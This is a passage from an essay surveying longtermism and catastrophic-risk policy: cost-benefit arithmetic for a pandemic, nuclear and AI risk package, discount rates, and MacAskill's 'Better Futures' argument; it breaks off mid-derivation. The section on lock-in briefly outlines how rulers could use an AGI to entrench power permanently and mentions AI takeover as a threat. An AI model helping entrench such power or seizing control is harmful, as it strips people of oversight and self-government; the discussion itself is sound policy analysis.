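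Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or infer it from what people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets or how much more employers have to pay for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wage data and European ones on surveys. The $11.8 million figure reflects how people value small risks, and does not mean that anyone would agree to be killed for that sum.

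### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next hundred years, they use Toby Ord's risk estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Informed people dispute all these figures.

1. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all three for a century is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 17%.
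2. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is about 1.85% per decade.
3. World population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine. Each American's risk of dying in one this decade is 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%. It is about 1% after allowing for people who will die of something else first.
4. A package of preventive measures costing less than $400 billion cuts the decade's risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points (pp). Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055pp.
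5. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
6. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
7. Suppose that the government pays the whole cost now and the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, $1.27 trillion becomes $646 billion.

The package's benefit exceeds its cost by almost $250 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, a share worth $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if Americans not yet born are ignored. It costs about $1,200 per citizen over the decade and reduces each citizen's risk by an amount worth about $1,960.

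Shulman and Thornley say that a 1% risk of dying in a catastrophe this decade is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. Based on 41,000 road deaths a year, it is closer to eight times, but that is still startling given how much governments do about road safety.

Ord's figures do not exactly fit Shulman and Thornley's definition of a global catastrophe. His estimates for AI and pandemics are for existential catastrophes, and an AI that took permanent control of the world might leave most people alive. But his pandemic figure omits plagues that kill 5 billion people and still let humanity recover. For nuclear war, Shulman and Thornley assume at least 5 billion deaths, mostly from famine after smoke blocks the sun. Shulman expects a less severe famine than the one projected in the research behind that assumption, but he still expects billions of deaths.

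### A judgement about what the money would do

These doubts affect the $646 billion less than one might expect, because that sum is calculated from the 0.1pp cut in risk, not from the 17%. The starting risk matters only for judging whether such a cut is believable. If the decade's risk is 1.85%, a 0.1pp cut removes about a twentieth of it.

The figure of 0.1 percentage points is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement. They say that a full defence would take more room than they have, and instead ask the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours in 2025, which differ only in the things we are unsure about. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. This clarifies the claim and makes it sound modest, but adds no evidence for it.

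Their best estimate is higher, at 0.5 percentage points, which would remove more than a quarter of the danger. They say the benefit is then over 5 times the cost, though it works out to about 8 times. If they also use the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

Someone who thinks Ord's risk estimates are ten times too high should probably also expect a cut in risk ten times smaller, since removing a twentieth of a small risk does less than removing a twentieth of a large one. The last two rows of this table come from putting these smaller cuts through the same formula and are not Shulman and Thornley's own figures.

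| Version | Cut in the decade's risk | Benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious ($7 million a life, 7% discount) | 0.1pp | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| Cautious, only Americans alive today | 0.1pp | $517 billion | $1.30 |
| Cautious prices, larger cut | 0.5pp | $3.2 trillion | $8 |
| Central ($11.8 million a life, 3% discount) | 0.5pp | $8.05 trillion | $20 |
| Cautious, risk and cut ten times smaller | 0.01pp | $65 billion | $0.16 |
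| Central, risk and cut ten times smaller | 0.05pp | $805 billion | $2 |

By the same arithmetic, the cautious version breaks even when the package cuts the decade's risk by about 0.062pp, so the package would still be worth its cost if the cut were about a third smaller than 0.1pp, but not if it were much smaller than that. The central version breaks even at about 0.025pp, a twentieth of the cut Shulman and Thornley expect.

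The choice of prices therefore matters as much as the forecasts. A cut of 0.05pp is worth $805 billion at the central prices but only $323 billion at the cautious ones, which is less than the package costs. American health policy also commonly uses a price per year of healthy life. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley value the 0.1pp cut at $412 billion, which only just covers the cost. At the older, stricter price of $50,000, the package as a whole would not be worth its cost, though they believe many of its parts still would be.

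They also leave out some benefits. The same measures would prevent smaller disasters, and people may be willing to pay more to avoid an especially horrible death. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have both recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than on preventing accidental deaths. The sum also excludes foreigners, although a 0.1-percentage-point cut would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, nearly all of them outside the United States.

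### Most of the money goes on pandemics

Ord has objected that a package can pass a cost-benefit test on average while some of its parts fail. A government applying that test would fund only the parts that pass, and its programme might be much smaller.

Shulman and Thornley list the costs of their proposals in a footnote, and the amounts vary widely. In his 2023 budget, President Biden requested $88.2 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness, including prototype vaccines and better protective equipment. Shulman and Thornley double this to cover a decade. A Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor rivers and sewage across the country for genetic traces of new pathogens, would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention would cost $80 million a year. They allow up to $10 billion for reducing nuclear risk, for example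 by taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert and helping inspectors verify compliance with nuclear agreements. Another $10 billion would go to AI safety research and governance. The total for the decade is $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion.

Nearly $300 billion of this would go on biological threats, while AI, which accounts for more than half of the risk on Ord's figures, would get $10 billion. We can work out how much each part must achieve to break even at the cautious prices, again using figures that are not in their paper:

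- the AI spending must remove about one part in 700 of the decade's risk from AI;
- the nuclear spending must remove about one part in 330 of the risk of nuclear war;
- the biological spending must remove about 15% of the risk from engineered pandemics.

The AI and nuclear parts could pass even if Ord's risk estimates were ten times too high, provided the money does any real good, which is not certain. Shulman and Thornley warn that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures, and nobody has measured how much AI safety research lowers the chance of a disaster.

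The biological part needs a much larger effect, but it has a better defence, because Shulman and Thornley can justify it even if it prevents no catastrophe as they define the term. One 2020 estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, which suggests a risk of about 1% a year. Cutting that to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year, and the biological measures would cost about $30 billion. The margin is thin, but the $16 trillion estimate was based on 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed toll has since passed 1.2 million.

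This is the strongest part of the case because it depends on how often something has already happened. It leaves only $20 billion to be justified by forecasts of nuclear war and AI disaster. But it also shifts the focus somewhat from preventing the deaths of 5 billion people to preventing another COVID-19.

### Outside the United States

The calculation works best for a large, rich country. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and Ord roughly estimates that its government values a statistical life at about a fifth of the American figure. The same package would therefore be worth about a twenty-fifth as much to Britain. Even the central figure of $8.05 trillion would shrink to about $320 billion, which is less than the cost.

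Shulman and Thornley reply that countries could share the cost. They give the example of a $1 trillion measure that would cut the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition. Ord agrees that such deals would help but adds that they are notoriously hard to reach, even when every party would gain.

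### Discount rates since 2023

Circular A-4, the White House's guidance to US agencies on cost-benefit analysis of regulations, has changed twice since 2023. Under the 2003 version, agencies were supposed to use discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The revision of November 2023 dropped the 7% rate, as the National Law Review explained, and set a default of 2% that falls to 1.1% for effects about 140 years away. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the White House rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version.

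Much of the package is federal spending rather than regulation, and a companion document, Circular A-94, covers that spending. In April 2025 the White House budget director also revoked the 2023 version of that circular and reinstated the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). Because of the change, the consultancy Michael Baker International (2026) advises applicants for federal disaster-mitigation grants that the discount rate is back at 7% and that they will need to show stronger and more immediate benefits.

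The cautious estimate already used a 7% discount rate, so the reversal does not change it. If each life is valued at $7 million, a cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points is worth $1.04 trillion at a 2% discount rate, $945 billion at 3% and $646 billion at 7%. The package passes the cost-benefit test at all three rates because ten years is too short for discounting to reduce the benefits below the costs.

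Discounting reduces benefits to later generations far more. A constant 7% discount rate divides a benefit a century away by about 870, while a 2% rate divides it by about 7. Under the restored rules, a measure that mainly helps people in the next century therefore has almost no chance of passing a cost-benefit test on the basis of its benefits to them.

The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* notes that the 2023 version of the circular also explained when agencies could consider effects abroad. That guidance is gone too. Its loss doesn't affect a calculation that counts only Americans, but it makes the millions of foreign lives harder to include.

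### Why strong longtermism overshoots

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they claim that a democratic government cannot use the best-known argument for it, even if it is sound. According to that argument, if it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, then even a minute cut in the risk of extinction is worth almost any sacrifice by people now alive. This implies that governments should spend vastly more on prevention than anyone would vote for.

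On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 100 trillion future people, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives. At $7 million a life, a government should be willing to pay $7 trillion for it. That is more than 17 times the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package, for a reduction in risk 100,000 times smaller. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists never to argue by counting future people and then applying the dollar values that agencies use for the lives of their own citizens. A government that funded everything this method justified would soon lose the support of most voters.

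They also describe what a strong longtermist government might do. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay out of fields that pose even a very small existential risk. It could build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps far underground, and keep their residents permanently isolated and trained to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes on consumption and cut spending on Social Security, medical care, parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation of new technology might also deprive people of cures for diseases.

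Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it, and they add that there are clear moral objections to forcing it on people. Cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem because it starts from what citizens are willing to pay, so it seldom requires them to pay much more than is in their own interest.

They think that longtermists would give up little by accepting this limit. The best ways of reducing existential risk, such as AI safety research and better biosecurity, would pass a cost-benefit test anyway. Further spending would achieve less because each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. In their example, there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is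 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and an early-warning system would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other would remove only another 0.25.

The example shows that returns diminish, but not that a strong longtermist should be content. On the restricted estimate, eliminating 0.25 percentage points of extinction risk is still worth 250 billion lives. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much existential risk would remain under their policy, and they say their graph comparing interventions is not to scale. A better reason for longtermists to accept the limit is that they would probably achieve less if they asked for more.

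Shulman and Thornley also make a political argument. Nearly everyone would benefit from a safer world, but campaigning for one is rarely in a person's own interest, because the campaigner bears much of the burden and gets a tiny share of the benefit. Politicians have little to gain from it either. Longtermists are willing to do the work, but other people may fear that longtermists with influence would sacrifice the present to the future. Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to commit to the limits set by cost-benefit analysis, in private lobbying as well as in public, and to keep to them even after governments have funded every measure that passes.

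### Ord's reply

Ord rejects the claim that longtermism has to demand too much of the present. He argues in *The Precipice* that many moral views treat extinction as especially bad, and that some of their reasons concern the past. Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. Someone moved by this idea might feel a special duty not to let their generation break a chain of some 10,000. This duty does not grow with the number of people who might live in the future, so it gives no reason to impoverish the present for a one-in-a-billion improvement.

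Someone can think that people matter equally whenever they live without demanding unlimited sacrifice for future generations. Most of us believe that people matter equally wherever they live, but still think there are limits to what a government may take from its citizens to help foreigners. Ord's proposals are restrained. He suggests that the world spend at least a hundred times as much as it does now on protecting its future, and perhaps 1% of its income in the longer term.

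He also argues that politicians may sometimes go beyond what the public already wants. Voters elect leaders partly for their judgement, and we admire those who argued for ending slavery before most people agreed with them.

Thornley accepts that some longtermist arguments do not demand too much, but he doubts that a government could use them to set a budget. Burke's partnership gives people a reason to care about extinction, but a finance ministry can't use it to work out how large a cut in risk to require for each billion dollars. This is a fair point about budgeting, though much of the precision in the cost-benefit answer comes from a 0.1pp figure that nobody has measured. Ord's reply succeeds against the claim that caring about extinction for its own sake leads to extreme policies. It does not defend the argument based on the number of future people against the same charge, unless something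 else limits what that argument can demand.

### Altruistic willingness to pay

Shulman and Thornley still allow concern for the distant future to influence government policy, through what they call altruistic willingness to pay. This is people's willingness to pay for things that do not benefit them, such as the survival of a wilderness they never expect to visit. The law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argued in 2017 that agencies should count it, because people are worse off when others violate their moral commitments.

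There are precedents for counting the value people place on things they do not use themselves. When the US Department of Justice analysed a rule on access to public buildings, it considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make the buildings accessible to those who do, and noted that even a few pennies each would justify the rule. In 1989 a federal appeals court struck down a way of measuring environmental damage because it left out the value people place on the existence of wilderness.

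The same reasoning could justify spending on what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, which do little for people now alive but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge from which survivors could rebuild. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each for such goods, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges.

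Shulman and Thornley consider the objection that cost-benefit calculations should leave out altruism. If I care about my neighbours, I care about the taxes they pay as well as the benefits they receive, so counting only the benefits would exaggerate what I want. But future generations will not pay for today's refuges, so there is no such cost to subtract for them. A critic might also say that charities should provide things like refuges. Shulman and Thornley reply that some people will contribute only if they know others are contributing too, and governments can guarantee that.

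Under this arrangement, future people count only for as much as present people choose to pay on their behalf. A strong longtermist will think this far too little, but longtermists in a democracy can try to persuade their fellow citizens to care more. Baum had similarly suggested that the far future could inspire people to act even if the case for acting does not need it.

### How people judge extinction

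Shulman and Thornley are optimistic about persuasion partly because of an experiment in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019). It tested Parfit's prediction that most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills nearly everyone than between that war and extinction. The researchers asked 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. The researchers counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

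The researchers had randomly divided the participants into five groups, who read different versions of the question.

- With no further prompting, 23% found extinction uniquely bad.
- When the text asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and pointed out that survivors could go on to a long future, 50% did.
- When the text said that survivors would recover and humanity would then enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression, 77% did.
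- When the victims were zebras, 44% did.
- When the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, 47% did.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the victims and overlook the future that extinction would prevent. The zebra and sterilisation versions support this, because both give people less immediate suffering to think about. A repeat with 855 Americans gave lower figures for the first three versions (19%, 39% and 67%), and the effect of sterilisation was no longer statistically significant. Among people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting.

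All these percentages exclude participants who did not rank the outcomes in the expected order, who made up 10% to 22% of each group in the British sample. The 77% also depends on promising people a utopia. The rise from 23% to 50% is a fairer test of longtermist persuasion, but the 50% came from people who had just read a text that told them what to think about.

More recent surveys are less encouraging for Shulman and Thornley. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans what share of the world's income should go towards reducing the risk of extinction. The median answer was 11%, compared with the 2% they believed the world already spends. By that standard, the public wants far more than a $400 billion package. But when the researchers asked another 251 Americans to rank eight problems by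 importance, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

In a further experiment with 568 Americans, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value did not lead participants to give extinction a higher priority either. Their median estimate of its likelihood this century was 5%, compared with 12% among people without the training. Hearing the case for longtermism might do more than a lesson in expected value. But neither team asked people what they would themselves pay to protect future generations, so the $5 a year is still an assumption.

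## Longtermist aims beyond survival

A government that followed Shulman and Thornley's advice would protect its living citizens from catastrophe and perhaps build some refuges. It would do little to make the future better if humanity survives, which some longtermists consider at least as important as survival itself. People alive today have much less to gain from that aim, so the longtermist case for it depends most clearly on claims about the distant future.

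### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument for longtermism proves less than many longtermists believe. If its premises are right, philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to reducing the risks from nuclear weapons, AI and biotechnology. Greaves and Tarsney call this minimal longtermism. Expansive longtermism goes further in three ways, and someone could accept one of them without the others.

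| | Minimal | Expansive |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to improve the far future | Perhaps only reducing risks from technology | Very many, with little else in common |
| Decisions that the far future settles | Some choices about budgets, careers and regulation | Nearly all decisions by nearly everyone |
| Spending at which the far future stops taking priority | Perhaps 2% of world income | Possibly not even at 50% |

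The standard argument does not cover most decisions. A transport minister cannot give the transport budget to AI safety researchers, and someone choosing breakfast has no option that directly reduces the risk of nuclear war. An expansive longtermist can reply that a nutritious breakfast makes someone slightly more productive, which affects economic growth, which probably makes some difference to the far future. If the future is vast enough, even this tiny effect outweighs how the breakfast tastes. But if the best longtermist projects are only ten or a hundred times better than bednets, effects this small may not matter. Greaves and Tarsney find this reply suggestive but inconclusive.

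The same uncertainty affects how much the world should spend. Greaves and Tarsney assume that it now spends about $1 billion a year on existential risk and that each doubling of the budget does the same amount of additional good. If the next dollar spent this way does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to someone in extreme poverty, the ideal budget is about 0.25% of world income. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the ideal budget is 71%, which leaves each person about $3,600 a year to live on. They believe each of these views is held by some longtermists. They doubt a society could sustain the larger budget, because people would burn out or rebel. They also suspect that, beyond a modest sum, the best ways to reduce risk would be things like good government and education, which also help people alive today.

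### What would make an improvement last

Because extinction is permanent, preventing it can affect the far future. Anyone who wants to improve the far future in another way must explain why the improvement would last. Greaves and Tarsney consider five candidates.

**Indirect risk reduction.** Better education, better forecasting and peace between the great powers could make an existential catastrophe less likely. Their effects would last for the same reason as those of direct prevention. Many governments and charities already pursue such goals for the sake of people alive today, so extra money may achieve little. Greaves and Tarsney make exceptions for long-range forecasting, which few people fund, and for health systems in poor countries.

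**Saving money to give later.** Patient philanthropists invest their money so that a later generation can give away a larger sum. Suppose a fund earns 3% a year after inflation for 200 years while the cost of saving a life rises by 1% a year. It could save about 50 times as many lives as the original gift would save now. But this requires the fund to survive and its trustees to stay honest. With a 1% chance each year of losing everything, the expected benefit is only about 7 times that of giving now, and with a 2% chance it is slightly smaller than giving now. Greaves and Tarsney still find it very plausible that some additional saving would be worthwhile, since so few donors do it. The benefit need not be permanent, since the fund might simply buy bednets in 2226.

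**Faster growth.** The economist Tyler Cowen argues that faster growth could make people better off at every later date. Greaves and Tarsney are unconvinced, because extra wealth eventually adds little to happiness and the Earth can support only so many people. If living standards have a ceiling, faster growth just brings humanity to it sooner. Reaching the ceiling ten years early in a future of a million years adds at most one part in 100,000 to its value, no more than cutting the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point would add. Some longtermists also think growth would shorten the time of perils, a period of high existential risk that ends once humanity becomes safe. But growth could also bring dangerous technology sooner, and Greaves and Tarsney cannot tell which effect is larger.

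**Space settlement.** The universe is expanding, so each year some galaxies move permanently out of reach, and starting earlier could increase how much we can ever settle. Longtermists could fund new propulsion systems or test bases on the Moon, or work on laws that make settlement attractive to everyone involved. Greaves and Tarsney consider this one of the most promising candidates, but if Bostrom is right that the timing matters less than whether settlement happens at all, preventing extinction still comes first.

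**Better values and institutions.** A world of liberal democracies and a world of surveillance states might both be stable, and people today might be able to influence which one we get. Greaves and Tarsney are very uncertain about this, because talented people have tried to change values and institutions for thousands of years, in competing directions. No clear mechanism makes a reform permanent, so any estimate of success is largely a guess. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that when the evidence is this weak, we should perhaps stay close to the assumption that a given choice hardly changes humanity's long-term prospects.

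### Survival multiplied by value

MacAskill has since made a stronger case for improving the future. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, opens a series of essays from Forethought, the research organisation where he works. He splits the expected value of the future into two factors:

*value of the future = chance of survival × value if we survive*

Survival here means getting through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future nearly worthless, such as extinction or a takeover by AI. The second factor is how good the future would be if humanity survives, as a fraction of the best future it could feasibly achieve. MacAskill uses an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future 10% as good as it could be, which are figures close to his own views.

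- As things stand, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.
- If survival were certain, it would be worth 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02.
- If survival were no more likely but always led to the best future, it would be worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72.

Making a surviving future as good as possible therefore adds 36 times as much value as guaranteeing survival. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% of the best possible would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

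Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives other inputs, which produce ratios from 1.9 to 9,801. The last row of this table is an optimist's view, added for comparison.

| Chance of survival | Value if we survive | Gain from perfecting survival | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
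| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

Perfecting the future adds more whenever the second percentage is lower than the first, so the argument holds even if neither percentage is extreme.

Forethought adds that a world on the brink of catastrophe is probably badly run in other ways. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a well-run world, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or a badly run one, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The averages are still 20% and 10%. But anyone who prevents a catastrophe has probably done so in the badly run world, and the future they save is worth only 1.9% on average.

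None of this shows what a donation would achieve, since nobody can perfect either factor. Forethought guesses that the problem of mediocre futures is about 100 times as large as the problem of survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected. Multiplying those guesses would favour work on better futures by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Yet MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work have broadly similar priority, because he is much less sure that anyone can make progress on the quality of the future. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment by itself, but deciding who owns other star systems, or what rights an AI should have, takes laws and often treaties. Work on better futures might also take years to have an effect, and advanced AI could arrive before then.

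### How far short would a good future fall?

The 10% figure is a stronger claim than it looks. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) measure value by gambles. For example, one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and extinction is better than getting the second for certain. Someone who accepts the 10% figure must therefore think that an 11% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than guaranteed survival. Most people would surely refuse that gamble.

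Moorhouse and MacAskill test the idea on what they call common-sense utopia, a world where a hundred billion people live in freedom and happiness, war has ended, nature has recovered, and few animals suffer. Such a world could still fall far short of the best possible one, though they admit this is not intuitively obvious. Slave-owning societies often did not see slavery as wrong, and a future society could fail to recognize an equally serious wrong, such as owning conscious digital minds as property. It might also misjudge what is valuable, filling the universe with blissful machines when friendship and understanding also matter, or neglecting bliss when nothing else matters. On the view that more happy lives are always better, a utopia confined to one solar system would miss nearly all the value it could have created.

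They suggest that the value of a future is more like a product than a sum, so that one serious failure greatly reduces the value of the whole. Their simple model multiplies five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future then scores about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand scores 0.48 or more. Most of that gap comes from the multiplication. If we average the five factors instead, the typical future scores 0.5 and the best one in a thousand about 0.87, so an ordinary future is more than half as good as an excellent one.

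They also ask which moral views would count common-sense utopia as nearly ideal. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect society in the Milky Way achieves only about one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A view that puts a fairly low cap on how much good humanity can do rates such a society higher, but it has odd consequences. If it totals good and bad separately, one star system's worth of misery can ruin a universe of happy people. If it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the cap, adding a single utopia to a vast future with equal amounts of good and bad turns that future from worthless to nearly ideal.

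These are real problems, but someone who would refuse the gamble may find them easier to accept than the gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that judgements about such futures are especially prone to bias because experience and theory constrain them so little.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines whether people might also reach a narrow target by aiming for it. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and faulty reasoning, but people with different starting points might still reach different conclusions or ignore the advice. Trade is more promising, because people with modest ideals could have the Milky Way while total utilitarians took the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Threats could undo much of this good, since a group could extort concessions by threatening to create something that others find terrible.

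These arguments changed MacAskill's estimate of how good a surviving future would be. In *What We Owe the Future* he put it below 1% of its potential, later he moved close to 10%, and he then settled on 5% to 10%. At an 80% chance of survival, those estimates imply a ratio of at least 396, then about 36, then between 36 and 76. All of them favour improving the future, but the size of the ratio deserves little trust when argument alone can change it tenfold.

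### Lock-in

Even if most futures are mediocre, the washing-out hypothesis could still mean that nobody today can improve them. MacAskill replies in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that some values and regimes could soon become permanent. He uses a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Society may still change after that, but within a much narrower range.

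Rulers die, their heirs disagree with them, subjects rebel and foreign armies invade. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, might remove these limits. A government that dominated the world could make a constitution permanent in four steps:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AGI authority over the AI systems and robots that serve as police and soldiers.
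3. It stores copies in many places, so that no single attack can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original version to check that the working versions have not drifted from their goal.

The rulers would not need all of this at the start. If they could hold power securely for 10 years, they might use the time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". This possibility makes a concern about the distant future urgent, because the last chance to prevent a permanent regime could come well before the regime has the means to last forever. He expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty over the future's value, and thinks most of that third will come from something other than extinction or AI takeover.

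His historical examples are better evidence that rulers want to entrench their beliefs than that they can. Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass. To lock in their values where Mary failed, someone must build an AGI that reliably keeps the goals they gave it, which is an unsolved problem.

MacAskill has a better argument against longtermists who think that only extinction has predictable long-run effects. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, aliens might settle our part of the universe. These possibilities could make preventing extinction worth about 75% less. An AI takeover would probably leave a civilisation run by AI. Anyone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the far future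 is therefore claiming to know which of two civilisations would be better, and so cannot dismiss all other judgements of that kind as guesswork.

Some of the measures in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* would also protect people alive today. Companies could build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, and governments could buy military AI from several suppliers so that no one company controls it all. Other proposals, such as a treaty clause requiring international agreement before anyone claims resources beyond the solar system, would do little for people alive today.

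### Preventing the worst futures

Multiplying the chance of survival by the value of the future if we survive gives a reason to protect survival only if that future's expected value is positive, which Forethought assumes. Suppose that survival has a 99% chance of leading to a future worth 0.1 and a 1% chance of leading to one full of suffering, worth −10. The expected value is then −0.001, slightly worse than extinction, which is worth 0. Eliminating the chance of the terrible future would matter far more than making survival more likely.

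Some longtermists therefore give priority to "s-risks", risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Althaus and Gloor, in an essay for the Foundational Research Institute, call reducing them a neglected priority. People can reach this position by giving suffering more moral weight than happiness, by considering terrible futures more likely than other people do, or by holding that the good in a future has an upper limit while the bad has none. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that this last view may end up favouring extinction.

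In practice, much of this work resembles the effort to prevent a bad lock-in. Forethought worries that the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually sadistic and might torture their enemies for entertainment. Threats are another concern, since carrying out even a few could cause enough suffering to outweigh a great deal of happiness. Forethought notes that little has been published on how to prevent them, partly because researchers fear that spreading the idea would make threats more common.

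MacAskill says s-risks might be the top priority, depending on one's values and on what anyone can do about them, although his essays concentrate on making good futures better. Reducing s-risks and improving good futures can conflict, because a plan that makes the best future more likely may also make the worst one more likely. A person who gives suffering extra weight may prefer a dull but safe world.

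### Feedback and grand designs

A malaria charity can count deaths and change course if its nets do not work, but people who draft a space treaty will never learn whether a clause in it improved the far future. Longtermists already disagree about what would count as an improvement. Greaves and Tarsney list faster space settlement as a promising aim, whereas Forethought suggests delaying it so that the first country or company to arrive does not keep all of space for itself.

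Speculation about aims beyond survival has little to check it. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a reader's response, calls his argument "surprisingly robust" but too speculative about how the future will go. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, another reader complains that Forethought has one very specific picture of the world after AGI when it should prepare for many. Past utopians also had specific pictures, and people who believe a plan will benefit trillions may find it easy to excuse harm to those in its way.

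MacAskill agrees that committing to a particular ideal now would be a great mistake. He told 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society after AGI would look like. He proposes aiming for "viatopia" rather than utopia, meaning a condition from which society could find its own way to a very good future. Existential risk would be very low, many possible futures would still be open, and people with many different moral views would thrive and make major decisions after careful reflection. Forethought therefore recommends that major new laws expire unless legislators renew them. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with interim agreements of this kind and replaced them about nine years later.

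This is a good reply to the charge of utopianism, and it partly answers the complaint about feedback, because people can see within their lifetimes whether power is becoming concentrated or a law has lapsed. But keeping the future open could require a great deal of power. One option Forethought considers is for one country or coalition to build a lead in AI large enough to let it slow down at the critical moment. Forethought admits that this might produce a single, extremely powerful entity, and so increase the risk of the autocracy it wants to prevent.

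## Doubts that the far future can be weighed

Survival and better futures are worth this much effort only if the future will be long and people today can foresee how to affect it. Some philosophers accept that future people matter as much as we do but doubt one or both of these conditions. David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University, who edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Greaves and Barrett, has developed these doubts in several papers. For the sake of argument, he accepts the longtermist aim of maximising the expected total happiness of everyone who will ever live, but he disputes longtermists' calculations.

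### Why a dangerous world is worth less to save

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts from a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The value of the future is v for each century, multiplied by the chance that humanity gets through it:

*value of the future = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r*

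If the risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth only 4v. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999v.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. Survival brings v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for the rest, which comes to v/r.
3. The gain is f × r × v/r, or f × v.

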